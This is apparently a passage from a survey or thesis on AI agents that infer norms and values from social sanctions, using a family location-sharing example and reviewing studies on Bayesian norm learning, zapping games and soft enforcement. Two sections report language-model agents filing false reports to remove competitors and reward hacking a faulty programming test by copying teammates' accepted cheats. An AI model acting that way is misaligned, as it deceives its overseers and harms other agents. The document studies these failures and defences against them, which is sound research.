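If Harold's scowl were a numerical reward of −1, it would affect only whoever received it, and anyone who gained more than 1 from posting would carry on. As information, it can also change what Grace does if she sees it, or what a cousin does after hearing the story. Leibo and colleagues give the example of telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears the remark, but the friend may judge the next prime minister by it. People also learn from their culture whether a reaction counts as approval or disapproval, whereas a reward has its sign built in.

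As with Frank's approval, an agent has a reason to hide its posts from Harold if it treats scowls as rewards, but not if it treats them as information.

Leibo and colleagues don't deny that incentives affect people, but they argue that their theory explains the same behaviour more simply. Economists dispute this, and no experiment in the paper settles it. Their definition of a sanction is also hard to apply on the spot, because a scowl counts only if it changes what somebody would do. Even if the theory is right, a sanction is evidence of what people consider appropriate, which may differ from what any of them values.

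### Four readings of one complaint

Suppose Harold complains after the agent publicly posts Frank's location while Harold and Frank are together. The complaint could be evidence of a shared norm, of Harold's own values, of something about Frank, or of an attempt to steer the agent. More than one of these can be true.

If there is a shared norm against revealing a companion's location, the agent should expect the same objection from other people and change how it treats all of Frank's companions. The best test is whether people with no connection to Harold react the same way. Suppose the agent assigns 40% probability to a shared norm, 40% to Harold's private values and 20% to steering, treating these as exclusive for simplicity. A classmate who has never met Harold then objects to a similar post. If such an objection would occur 80% of the time under a shared norm and 30% of the time otherwise,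 the probability of a shared norm rises to 64%.

Whether strangers sanction an action is the right test only for a norm of society at large. Leibo and colleagues distinguish conventions with a *generic* scope, which apply among strangers, from *narrow* ones, which belong to a family or a circle of friends. Rashidi and Kapadia likewise describe groups of college students who share expectations about how to use technology with each other. If Harold's rule is a family rule, Grace and the cousins will enforce it, but strangers won't.

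If the complaint reflects Harold's own values, the agent should raise its estimate of how highly Harold ranks privacy and leave its estimates for everyone else unchanged. On this reading, Harold will object no matter who reveals his location, even when nobody else present minds. If he also keeps his accounts private and never posts from restaurants, he probably does care about privacy.

The complaint may also be evidence about what Frank values, if he cares about Harold or about what the family thinks of him. The agent should then update its estimate of how much weight Frank gives to Harold's wishes or to his own standing. To distinguish the two, it can watch what Frank does when Harold would never find out. If he still keeps Harold's location private, he probably cares about Harold's privacy. If he protects it only when relatives are likely to see the post, he is more likely protecting his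 reputation.

Finally, Harold may be complaining to get something. Suppose he objects to the agent's messages to Grace because he plans to take Frank somewhere she has forbidden. The agent should then learn about Harold's plans without changing its estimates of norms and values. Checking whether Harold gains from the change he demands is a weak test, because almost anyone with a genuine grievance gains when it is resolved. A better test is whether he also complains when he would gain nothing or even lose by it. The agent can also check whether he follows the rule himself. Villatoro and colleagues used a version of this check in their simulation, where agents learned norms only from messages by agents that had cooperated before they punished. A patient manipulator could pass the last two tests, so an agent also needs defences against strategic complaints.

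### Whether sanctions reveal the principal's own values

Harold's complaint is evidence of how Frank ranks his values only if Harold would be more likely to complain if Frank had one ranking rather than another. This could be true in several ways, each of which depends on premises that could be false.

A complaint from the people around Frank may be evidence of what he values, because he may resemble them. That only works if the complaint reflects what those people value and Frank is typical of them. The first condition fails when people enforce rules they don't believe in. In the example from Yan and colleagues, Bob has to impose Alice's fine within two seconds or the system removes him, so the fine isn't evidence that he minds missed deadlines. Leibo and colleagues think something similar is common among people, who sanction partly because others do.

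The second premise fails for a dissenter. Suppose Frank puts recognition first in a family where everyone else puts privacy first. The agent is 95% sure of this from his actions, so it posts his Olympiad results and location publicly, and his relatives complain. If the agent assumes that a complaint is 1.5 times as likely when Frank himself puts privacy first, ten complaints multiply the odds that he does by about 58. The agent is then 75% sure that he puts privacy first, though his values haven't changed. An agent that serves a dissenter better receives more complaints, so it loses its correct belief about his values faster.

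That agent mistakenly counted ten relatives who share one attitude as ten independent pieces of evidence. It also wrongly assumed that Frank was typical of his family, although his own actions suggested otherwise. If it had considered that Frank might disagree with his relatives, it could have used their complaints to estimate how far he differs from them.

Someone who knows Frank well may also speak for him. If Grace scolds the agent because "he would hate people seeing that", her complaint is closer to testimony than to a sanction on her own behalf. Her testimony is useful if she knows what Frank thinks and reports his view instead of her own. Grace wants to know where her son is at all times, so the agent should trust her more when she says he dislikes being photographed than when she says he wants to be tracked.

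The remaining possibility, raised by Murukannaiah and colleagues, is that Frank's values depend partly on Harold's. In that case, Harold's complaint is evidence about Frank only if Frank hears of it, or at least foresees it, and minds. If Harold pays Frank's phone bill, Frank may mind only because of the money. He would then obey for as long as Harold pays, and an agent that recorded a new respect for privacy would be wrong.

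Even when Frank cares about Harold, his ranking may not have changed. He may value good relations with his family as much as he did before and have only learned that public posts damage them. In that case the complaint changes the value grounding. The agent should stop posting publicly when Harold is there but has no reason to become more private when Frank is alone. If the agent's list of values contains only pleasure, recognition, security and privacy, the agent cannot record this and will probably attribute it to privacy.

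### Why the strength of a complaint is hard to read

The agent may not be able to use sanctions to measure how much privacy each post takes away, because sanctions may not grow steadily with harm. In *Why norms are categorical*, Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) ask why governments sanction a ruler for using chemical weapons instead of for the number of civilians killed, when the deaths are presumably what matters. They answer that people who want to sanction together can coordinate on a type of act but not on a degree of harm.

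In a family version of the model, Harold and Grace each see one of the agent's posts and decide separately whether to confront Frank. With the payoffs from the paper's example, each gets 4 if both speak up or both stay silent. If only one speaks up, that person gets 0 and the other gets 2. If $x$ is the probability that Grace speaks up, Harold expects $4x$ from speaking and $2x + 4(1 - x)$ from silence. He should speak only if $x$ is above two-thirds.

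Suppose the rule is to object when more than 100 people have seen a post, and each person has only a rough idea of the number. Harold's estimate is 101. Grace's is about as likely to be below 100 as above it, so $x$ is about 50%, which is too low for him to object. Grace foresees this, so she stays silent at slightly higher estimates too, and the threshold keeps rising until nobody objects to anything. If objecting alone hurt Harold less, so that he needed less than a 50% chance of support, the threshold would fall until they objected to every post.

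Now suppose the rule is to object to any public post. One post in five is public, and Harold and Grace each misjudge whether a post is public 5% of the time. If Harold thinks a post was public, there is a 79% chance that Grace thinks so too, so he objects. If he thinks it was not, the chance is 6%, so he stays silent. This rule is stable. It also resembles Harold's actual ban, which covers public sharing regardless of how many people see the post.

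In such a family, a complaint is good evidence that a post was public, but the complaint would be just as likely if 30 people had seen the post as if 3,000 had. When Hoffman and colleagues also let the size of the sanction vary, thresholds still failed except under special payoffs, so a harsher reaction doesn't necessarily mean a worse act.

In the model, a threshold can still survive if everyone observes the harm exactly, if people can commit in advance, or if the harm comes in only a few levels. With ten equally likely levels and errors of one level, a threshold is stable when a person needs between 33% and 67% support before speaking up. A threshold can also survive when someone decides without needing anyone else's support. Harold decides for himself whether to go out with Frank again, so his decision may depend on how much the post exposed him. The agent might therefore learn more about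 degrees of harm from one person's private choices than from the whole family's outrage.

However, in experiments that Nardin and colleagues describe, whether people sanctioned an offender depended on how valuable that person was to them, while the seriousness of the offence determined how severe the sanction was. If somebody did react, the severity of the sanction would then be evidence of how serious the offence was. But Harold would be more forgiving of his nephew's phone than of a stranger's, so the agent would learn less from his silence about the post than about his affection for Frank.

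### What a person does after a penalty

An agent might try to settle what a sanction meant by watching whether Frank changes his behaviour. *Deviant or Wrong?* (Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao, 2018) tested how the effect of a penalty depends on what people know about the norm behind it. 418 participants played ten rounds of a trust game, with a new random partner each round. An investor could send 0, 4 or 8 units of money to a trustee, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The trustee then decided how much to send back. The investor could ask for at least half of the tripled amount (6 units after sending 4, or 12 after sending 8).

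In some groups, a trustee who ignored the request lost 5 units. Paying this penalty was always cheaper than complying. Some groups also read that most participants in an earlier survey had said trustees *should* return half, and others that most trustees *had* returned half. Both statements were true. The table gives the average share of the tripled money that trustees returned:

| | Half is 6 units | Half is 12 units |
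|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no information | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| "Most say you should" only | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| "Most did" only | 23.3% | 30.9% |
| Penalty only | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Penalty and "most say you should" | 42.7% | 31.6% |
| Penalty and "most did" | 32.1% | 22.2% |

Neither the penalty nor the information alone made a significant difference. Together, the penalty and the statement about what people should do raised returns significantly, but only when complying was cheap. When complying was expensive, combining the penalty with the statement about what others had done increased the proportion of trustees who returned nothing to 52%, compared with 26% in the group with no penalty or information.

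Bicchieri and colleagues suggest that trustees looked for an excuse, such as the belief that only those who had to return a small amount had done so. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the difficulty of reading Harold's complaint, because the investor who asks for the money also receives it. A trustee who sees only the request and the penalty can't tell whether the investor is applying a shared standard or acting out of self-interest. The survey evidence comes from people who gain nothing.

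The paper's model shows why one person may comply in one case and refuse in another. Here $k$ measures how much someone minds breaking the norm, relative to the money gained by breaking it. A trustee with 12 units keeps 6 by complying. Returning nothing leaves 7 after the penalty, less $6k$ for the discomfort of breaking the norm, so the trustee complies if $k$ is above 1/6. With 24 units, the threshold rises to 7/12. Without a penalty, it is 1 in both cases. When the penalty applies, someone with a $k$ of 1/3 would meet the smaller request and refuse the larger one, while caring about the norm equally in both cases.

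If Frank stops posting publicly after Harold complains, the agent should consider how much Frank gave up. He gives up little by not posting about an afternoon in Times Square, so he might stop for a norm he barely cares about. If he keeps posting from the Olympiad, he may still accept the norm but feel that following it there would mean giving up too much.

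## Systems that learn from sanctions

Researchers have built several systems that learn from sanctions, but none accounts for everything Harold's complaint might mean. Most treat a sanction as a sign that somebody broke a norm, or as a warning of future penalties.

The systems also differ in whose acts bring the sanctions. Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (posted online in 2020, but describing work from before 2016), distinguish *experiential* methods, in which an agent learns from reactions to its own acts, from *observational* methods, in which it watches how people react to others. Murukannaiah and colleagues proposed an experiential method. An observational agent could learn that Harold objects by seeing him scowl at a cousin's phone, without having to expose him itself.

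### Weighing one norm at a time

Some earlier observational methods needed frequent violations, so that there were sanctions to learn from. Oren and Meneguzzi's method needed people to comply nearly all the time, so that whatever they avoided was probably forbidden. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) combined evidence from sanctions with evidence from what people avoid.

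Their observer watches others move through a network of places and notes where somebody reacts angrily. It has a list of candidate norms, such as "never go to place *n*" or "after place *c*, go straight to *n*". For each candidate, it tracks the odds that the norm exists versus there being no norms at all. Odds are convenient because several norms can hold at once, so their probabilities need not add up to one.

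Suppose Frank's agent is watching a cousin's phone, which can share a location with everyone, with friends or with Grace alone. One candidate norm is "never share a relative's location publicly". Cranefield and colleagues start every candidate at odds of 0.5, so each is initially considered half as likely as there being no norms.

Let $p_{obs}$ be the chance that somebody notices a violation, $p_{sanc}$ the chance that they then react, and $p_{pun}$ the chance of a reaction that has nothing to do with norms. If the norm exists and the cousin breaks it, then

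$$P(\text{reaction}) = p_{pun} + (1 - p_{pun})\, p_{obs}\, p_{sanc}$$

If there are no norms, the chance of a reaction is $p_{pun}$. In the experiments, $p_{pun}$ was 0.01 and the other two were 0.99, so the chance of a reaction was 98% under the norm and 1% without it. A reaction therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 98, while silence after a violation divides them by about 50.

The cousin's choice is evidence too. In the model, people who comply choose evenly among the permitted options, and everyone else chooses evenly among all of them. If 99% comply, the cousin would post publicly one time in three without the norm and one time in 300 with it, so a public post divides the odds by 100. Together, the choice and the reaction multiply the odds as follows:

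| What the agent sees | If 99% of people comply | If 70% comply |
|---|---|---|
| The cousin tells friends, and nobody reacts | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| The cousin tells everyone, and a relative scowls | 0.98 | 29 |
| The cousin tells everyone, and nobody reacts | 0.0002 | 0.006 |

Suppose the odds that a family has a norm against public posts start at 0.5. If nearly everyone in the family complies with its norms, one scolded public post leaves the odds almost unchanged, at about 0.49, because public posts are rare if the norm exists and scoldings are equally rare if it doesn't. Two quiet posts to friends raise the odds to 1.1. If 30% of people ignore the norm, one scolded public post raises the odds from 0.5 to about 15.

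Cranefield and colleagues likewise found that sanctions made more difference when violations were common. They tested their method on a random network of 35 places with seven norms. After 20 observations with 1% violations, about 65% of the plans the observer considered acceptable complied with the norms, and it had ruled out only 4% of the compliant plans. Two older methods inferred so many norms that they ruled out at least 95% of the compliant plans. The test may have favoured the new method, because the norms were written in its notation.

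The values of 0.99 describe an unusually vigilant society. If Frank's relatives notice half of all violations and show disapproval of 30% of those, a scowl multiplies the odds by about 16 instead of 98. Silence then multiplies them by 0.85, so it is very weak evidence.

A larger problem is that Cranefield and colleagues count reactions based on personal values as noise, along with malice, and give this noise a 1% chance at every step. But if Harold cares a lot about privacy, he will scowl at every public post. At 70% compliance, three of his scowls multiply the odds of a shared norm by about 25,000, even if nobody else in the family minds. Cranefield and colleagues suggest giving less weight to people who often object to the conduct of trustworthy others. That might stop the agent from mistaking Harold's values for a norm, but it would not help the agent learn them.

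### Norms that people follow against their own interest

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) applies Bayesian learning to a game in which agents also have their own desires. A newcomer assumes that everyone else knows the same norms and mostly follows them. If it sees a hungry agent walk around a neighbour's apples instead of taking them, it becomes more confident that taking them is forbidden.

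The likelihood is the exponential choice model used in inverse reinforcement learning. For each candidate norm, the newcomer works out how valuable each action would be to someone who wanted apples and obeyed that norm. It then compares these predictions with what the agent did.

In the game, apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and each agent has a territory. The newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. It considered 68 candidate norms and accepted any whose probability reached 95%. After 300 steps, it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average. Earlier programs that learned norms by trial and error had needed millions of steps.

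However, only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. Some of the false ones overlapped with real ones, such as a rule about a river that was 40% dirty instead of 30%. Others came from coincidences. For example, the newcomer concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% dirty, but the others had kept the river cleaner than that. Similarly, Frank's agent might notice that his relatives never share their locations at four in the morning and infer a ban, when they are asleep.

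The newcomer also missed a real duty, which was for farmers to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner in time, and after 300 steps the newcomer gave this norm a probability of only about 40%.

These experiments did not include sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that sanctions would be both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to follow it. They could also help a system tell norms from coincidences. If a cousin shares a location at four in the morning and nobody objects, there is probably no ban on sharing it then.

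Three agents started without any norms. Each watched the others and tried out rules that might exist, and they converged on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose.

### Predicting what the group will punish

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces the *Classifier Norm Model*, which learns norms without a list of candidates. Agents can zap each other with a beam, and every agent has access to a record of all the zaps. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the record shows what the potential zapper saw just beforehand and whether it fired. The model treats firing as disapproval and not firing as approval.

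From this record, each agent trains a neural network classifier to predict from a single image whether the group would disapprove. The agent then gets a bonus for zapping someone when the classifier puts the chance of disapproval at 50% or more, and a penalty twice as large for zapping someone when the chance is lower. It gets neither if it doesn't zap anyone. Agents get no direct reward for obeying, but they are punished by being zapped. A first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes the agent for another 25 steps.

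Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games that require a group to agree on one way of cooperating. In the first, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone benefits if the group plants a single colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. In the second game, apples grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it did last, and grey agents have usually done none.

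The comparison agents used the same learning algorithm without the classifier or the bonus. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one berry colour or one kind of pollution, and they earned more in total, even after subtracting what they lost from being zapped. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the improvement came from better-aimed zaps.

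But some groups settled on blue, which was nobody's favourite. Switching the whole crop to red would have doubled the reward per berry for half the agents without reducing it for the others. If the agents happen to plant a lot of blue early and zap those who don't plant, their classifiers learn to approve of blue, and the group then enforces it. Anyone who inferred the agents' preferences from the zaps would have concluded that they preferred blue.

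Vinitsky and colleagues also stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps, because otherwise the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. They suspect that once punishment had eliminated a behaviour, the classifier received no more examples of it and stopped identifying it as forbidden. Similarly, if Frank's agent stopped exposing Harold, it would get no more scowls. It should infer that the scowls stopped because its own behaviour improved, not because Harold no longer minds.

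Agents that trained their classifiers only on the zaps they witnessed did better than the comparison agents but worse than those with the full record. Frank's agent will rarely have such a record, because relatives don't publish their complaints. The classifier can learn only norms with a visible cue, such as an agent's colour. It could not learn a ban on sharing locations without permission, because a post looks the same with or without permission.

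### Rules with no obvious use

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule *important* if obeying it directly benefits someone else, and *silly* if it gives nobody a direct material benefit. Its example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers for their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke. They also make far more than they need. On nine hunting trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him.

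An agent that used inverse reinforcement learning to work out what makes a good arrow might leave out the smoke and the dark feathers, and be mocked in the same way. A "silly" rule can still be related to values. The Awá, for example, associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors. An agent whose list of values contains only practical benefits could learn that bright feathers provoke mockery, but not why.

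Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help a group by showing its members whether people enforce rules at all. In their simulation, each of 100 members repeatedly decides whether to stay in the group, which is worthwhile only if enough of the others punish violations. Members must risk harm to find out whether a bystander will enforce an important rule, but they can get the same information from a silly rule without that risk. When enforcing silly rules was a small burden, groups with many of them were more likely to survive a false alarm that too few members punished violations, and they broke up faster when the number had in fact fallen too low. When enforcement was a larger burden, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly.

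*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested a related idea with agents that learned everything from scratch. The agents ate berries of 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. The poison took 100 steps to work and then cut the value of every later berry from 4 points to 1. Agents that ate a forbidden berry appeared to the others in a different colour. An agent earned 15 points for zapping one of these rule-breakers and lost 20 for zapping an innocent agent.

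Without any rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because they could not connect its effects with a berry eaten so long before. A ban on the poisonous berry helped. Adding a ban on one harmless berry helped further, because the agents got more practice at punishing and being punished. They ate less poison and were less likely to go back to zapping innocent agents. The extra rule also had drawbacks, and it raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training.

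In both studies, the agents benefited from learning how enforcement works. They didn't have to discover the rules, because Köster and colleagues' program marked the offenders and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agents knew the rules from the start. If Frank's relatives have a dozen petty rules about phones at dinner, his agent can find out who objects, how quickly and how openly, before it does anything that could seriously hurt Harold. But the agent should not conclude from a scolding over a phone that the family cares as much about phones as about privacy.

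### Messages and hints

People often use milder signals than a zap or a fine. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) describes *Nest*, which lets agents learn from three kinds of reaction. In the paper's example, Becka goes to a café with symptoms of COVID-19. Alice reports her, and Becka has to quarantine, which is a sanction. Charlie tells her that she could end up in quarantine, which is a direct message. David is cold towards her, which is a hint.

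The simulation has 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. They move between home, a park, a café and a clinic that offers vaccination, and they learn by trial and error which choices turn out well. The initial norm forbids infected agents from being in public places. An agent that breaks it can be forced into quarantine, which takes away 1 point. A direct message counts for 50% of a sanction and a hint for 30%, because the agents treat these reactions as signs that a sanction may follow.

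Tzeng and colleagues compared five societies. In one, nobody reacts to anything. In the other four, agents react with the same overall probability of 38%, either through sanctions alone or through a mixture of 20% sanctions and 18% something milder. In the "emotion" society, agents show their feelings, but nobody treats this as a warning of sanctions. The results, after each society had settled down, were:

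| Reactions | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 41% | 82% |
| Sanctions only | 78% | 20% | 37% |
| Sanctions and direct messages | 76% | 21% | 35% |
| Sanctions and emotion | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sanctions and hints (*Nest*) | 98% | 2% | 94% |

Hints seem to have worked very well, but the 22-point difference in healthy agents between *Nest* and the direct-message society does not show that hints work better than messages. Agents in the *Nest* and emotion societies also felt guilt or pleasure when they broke or kept a norm, which agents in the direct-message society did not.

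It is also puzzling that nearly all the agents in *Nest* got vaccinated, since the norm concerned only infected agents in public places. Tzeng and colleagues say the agents learned that vaccination was beneficial, but the experiment does not isolate how hints about staying home led them to learn this.

Agents in the simulation could misjudge who was ill, but they always understood each other's reactions, and those reactions were always honest. Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge that people deceive each other and withhold information. Frank's relatives do both. Harold might act coldly because he is tired, or threaten consequences he doesn't intend to carry out. A fixed weight of 30% would be too high for some people's hints and too low for others'.

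The weights also limit what an agent can learn. When David is cold to Becka, she updates her estimate of the chance of quarantine, but she doesn't learn whether he is frightened for himself, worried about an elderly parent or strict about rules. Tzeng and colleagues note that reactions could also convey values, and leave it to future work to build agents that make decisions in line with values.

### False reports

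Language-model agents can already report each other, and some do so dishonestly. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) put such agents into three competitive settings: marketing products on social media, competing for chatbot users, and fishing in a shared lake. The agents' instructions included norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. Any agent could report another, and at first every report led to the immediate removal of the accused.

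Half the agents in each group were well-behaved and half were not. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of the bad agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure computer code, both unrelated to the three settings. These agents broke the norms more often than the good ones. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they also filed many false reports, and some reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors. As a result, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

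In the fishing setting, however, the same kind of agent mostly reported real offenders. Removing any rival helps a marketing agent, but a fishing agent benefits most from removing those who take too many fish. The fishing agents' reports were mostly true even though the agents stood to gain from them, which supports the earlier point that whether Harold benefits from his complaint is a weak test of its honesty. A more useful test is whether he would benefit just as much if the complaint were false.

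Ye and Steinhardt then tried to make reporting harder to abuse. One method tracks each agent's reputation as a reporter. If $v$ of an agent's reports have proved valid and $f$ have proved false, its reputation is

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + f}$$

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports someone, the system adds the reporter's reputation to a running total for the accused, and a small language model checks the case once that total reaches 2/3. An agent with a poor record therefore can't trigger a check by itself. But it can hide false reports among true ones. An agent with 10 valid and 20 false reports still has a reputation of 0.36.

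An improved version penalizes each false report more than the one before. The first adds $k$ to the denominator, the second adds $2k$, and so on. With $k = 3$, the same record gives a reputation of about 0.02.

To score each method, Ye and Steinhardt measured how well it removed agents that broke norms while sparing those that didn't. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. They tested every method in 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent:

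| What happens to a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| It removes the accused at once | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| A small language model checks it first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| The same, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reports count according to the reporter's reputation | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| The same, with rising costs for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removing anyone whose report fails the check worked very well against agents instructed to abuse the system, but it also removed good agents that made an honest mistake. The version with rising costs never had the highest peak, but it ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is the safer choice when the kind of bad agent is unknown.

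A location agent could keep a similar score for everyone who complains to it, but deciding which complaints were false would be hard. Ye and Steinhardt's checker compared each report with written norms. Nobody has written down the norms of Frank's family, so the agent can't count a complaint as false just because it matches no norm the agent knows.

### Learning from someone else's punishment

In Leibo and colleagues' theory, a sanction can also deter people who only see or hear about it. Many language-model agents are not deterred this way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a particular test and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve within the rules. Vaid ran 17 experiments with more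 than 20,000 agents, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Only 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing which code the system had accepted. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Rejection only partly counteracted this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats. The next agent saw each cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of 172 (34%) still cheated. In another, the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. This reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, still far above the rate for agents working alone.

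One explanation is that the record taught the agents how to cheat as well as that the system rejected cheating. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and the rejected cheat was a working example of how to pass it. If Frank's agent sees Harold scold a cousin for revealing his location through a photo, it learns that Harold objects. It also learns that photos can reveal locations, which could be useful to an agent trying to get recognition for Frank.

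An explicit warning worked better than a label, as long as it came early enough. When the record carried no labels, a message from an honest teammate naming the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 to 18 cases out of 84. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In a separate experiment without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings. Vaid's agents were ordinary commercial models, whereas Villatoro and colleagues had built a response to messages into their simulated agents.

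The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so the percentages may not carry over to an agent that shares locations. Still, showing an agent other agents' punished mistakes may not stop it from repeating them.

### From norms to values

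These systems mostly learn which acts a group forbids and how likely a penalty is. They seldom learn how anyone ranks their values, and even a perfectly learned norm is compatible with different rankings. A family might ban public posts about relatives to protect their privacy, to keep burglars from finding out who is away, or out of respect for Harold, and its members would scowl at the same posts in all three cases. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan come closest to separating what people want from what they think they must do, but they take the wants as given and infer only the norms.

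Cranefield and colleagues' formula ignores differences in people's personal stakes, giving everyone the same 1% chance of reacting for personal reasons. Suppose the agent instead gave each person their own chance, and set Harold's at 80% for any post that reveals where he is. With the other numbers unchanged, his scowl would have a 99.6% chance under a shared norm and an 80% chance without one, so it would multiply the odds of the norm by only about 1.2. A scowl from a classmate with no personal stake, whose chance stayed at 1%, would still multiply them by 98.

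But the agent can arrive at the 80% only if it already has some idea of how much Harold values privacy and how much of it the post takes away. It has to estimate the norm and Harold's values together, because what it can infer about one from his scowl depends on the other.

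## Combining the three signals in one estimate

An agent has to put a post, a thumbs-down and a scowl on a common scale to learn from them together. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed doing this by treating every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. People who live with a pristine carpet could have walked on it but didn't, so a robot that arrives later can infer that it should go around.

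### Every signal as a choice

For each kind of feedback, the agent needs the set of options $C$ that the person had, and a mapping ψ (psi) from each option to the behaviour it stands for. Switching a robot off stands for what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still. Leaving it on stands for whatever it was going to do. The exponential choice model then applies to these behaviours. If $R_w$ is the score of a behaviour for someone with weights $w$ on their values, the probability that they choose option $c$ is

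$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, R_w(\psi(c))\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, R_w(\psi(c'))\right)}$$

Jeon and colleagues call ψ a grounding function, a term that is easy to confuse with "value grounding". The agent uses ψ to link a thumbs-down to a behaviour, and the value grounding to work out how much that behaviour reduces privacy.

Frank's own actions are the simplest case. His options are the audiences he could share his location with, and each is scored by its own reward, so $P(\text{action } a \mid w)$ is proportional to $\exp\left(\beta_{act} R_w(a)\right)$, as before.

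For approval, the options are a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. People tend to judge an agent relative to what they expected of it, so Jeon and colleagues let a thumbs-up stand for what the agent did, $a$, and a thumbs-down for what the person expected, $e$:

$$P(\text{thumbs-down} \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_{app} R_w(e)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta_{app} R_w(a)\right) + \exp\left(\beta_{app} R_w(e)\right)}$$

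Suppose Frank expected the agent to tell only his friends and Grace where he is, but it tells everyone. With the scores from Times Square and a β of 1, he gives a thumbs-down 73% of the time if he puts privacy first and 27% of the time if he puts recognition first. If he expected it to tell only Grace, the figures are 88% and 12%. The agent never observes what Frank expected, so it has to guess.

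Harold's complaint fits this scheme badly. Jeon and colleagues assume that all the feedback concerns one reward function. They point out that most systems have several stakeholders, and leave open how to combine their preferences. Harold complains because of his own values, so his complaint needs its own weights, $v$. He may also dislike confrontation. If $a'$ is what he wants the agent to do instead and κ (kappa) is what complaining costs him, an adapted formula is

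$$P(\text{complaint} \mid v) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_{san} [R_v(a') - \kappa]\right)}{\exp\left(\beta_{san} [R_v(a') - \kappa]\right) + \exp\left(\beta_{san} R_v(a)\right)}$$

The cost changes what the agent can learn. Suppose Harold's scores are the same as Frank's, β is 1, and Harold would have accepted a post to friends:

| Cost of complaining | Complains if privacy comes first | Complains if recognition comes first | A complaint multiplies the odds of "privacy first" by | Silence multiplies them by |
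|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 4.2 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 27% | 5% | 5.7 | 0.77 |

The harder Harold finds it to complain, the more an agent can learn about him from a complaint and the less it can learn from his silence. An agent that assumes he finds it easy to complain will therefore mistake his reluctance for indifference.

A complaint may also be about more than the latest post. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, model a supervisor who stops an agent once its mistakes have added up. Let $\Delta_t$ be how far the action at step $t$ fell short of the best one, λ (lambda) the supervisor's strictness, and ρ (rho) a number up to 1 that sets how slowly old mistakes fade. If the supervisor has not yet intervened, the chance that they do so at step τ (tau) is

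$$1 - \exp\left(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\tau - t} \Delta_t\right)$$

This model could describe Harold's complaints if $\Delta_t$ measures the shortfall by his values. With λ at 0.5, ρ at 0.8 and a shortfall of 1 for every public post, he has a 39% chance of complaining about the first post, 59% about the second if he let the first go, and 70% about the third if he let both go. If he first complains after the third post, an agent that attributed the complaint entirely to that post would look for something special about it and find nothing.

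Once every signal has a likelihood, the agent can multiply them:

$$P(\text{action, approval signal, sanction} \mid w, v) = P(\text{action} \mid w) \times P(\text{approval signal} \mid w) \times P(\text{sanction} \mid v)$$

### Frank and Harold in numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The agent starts with even odds on whether Frank puts recognition or privacy first, and a 50% probability that Harold puts privacy first.

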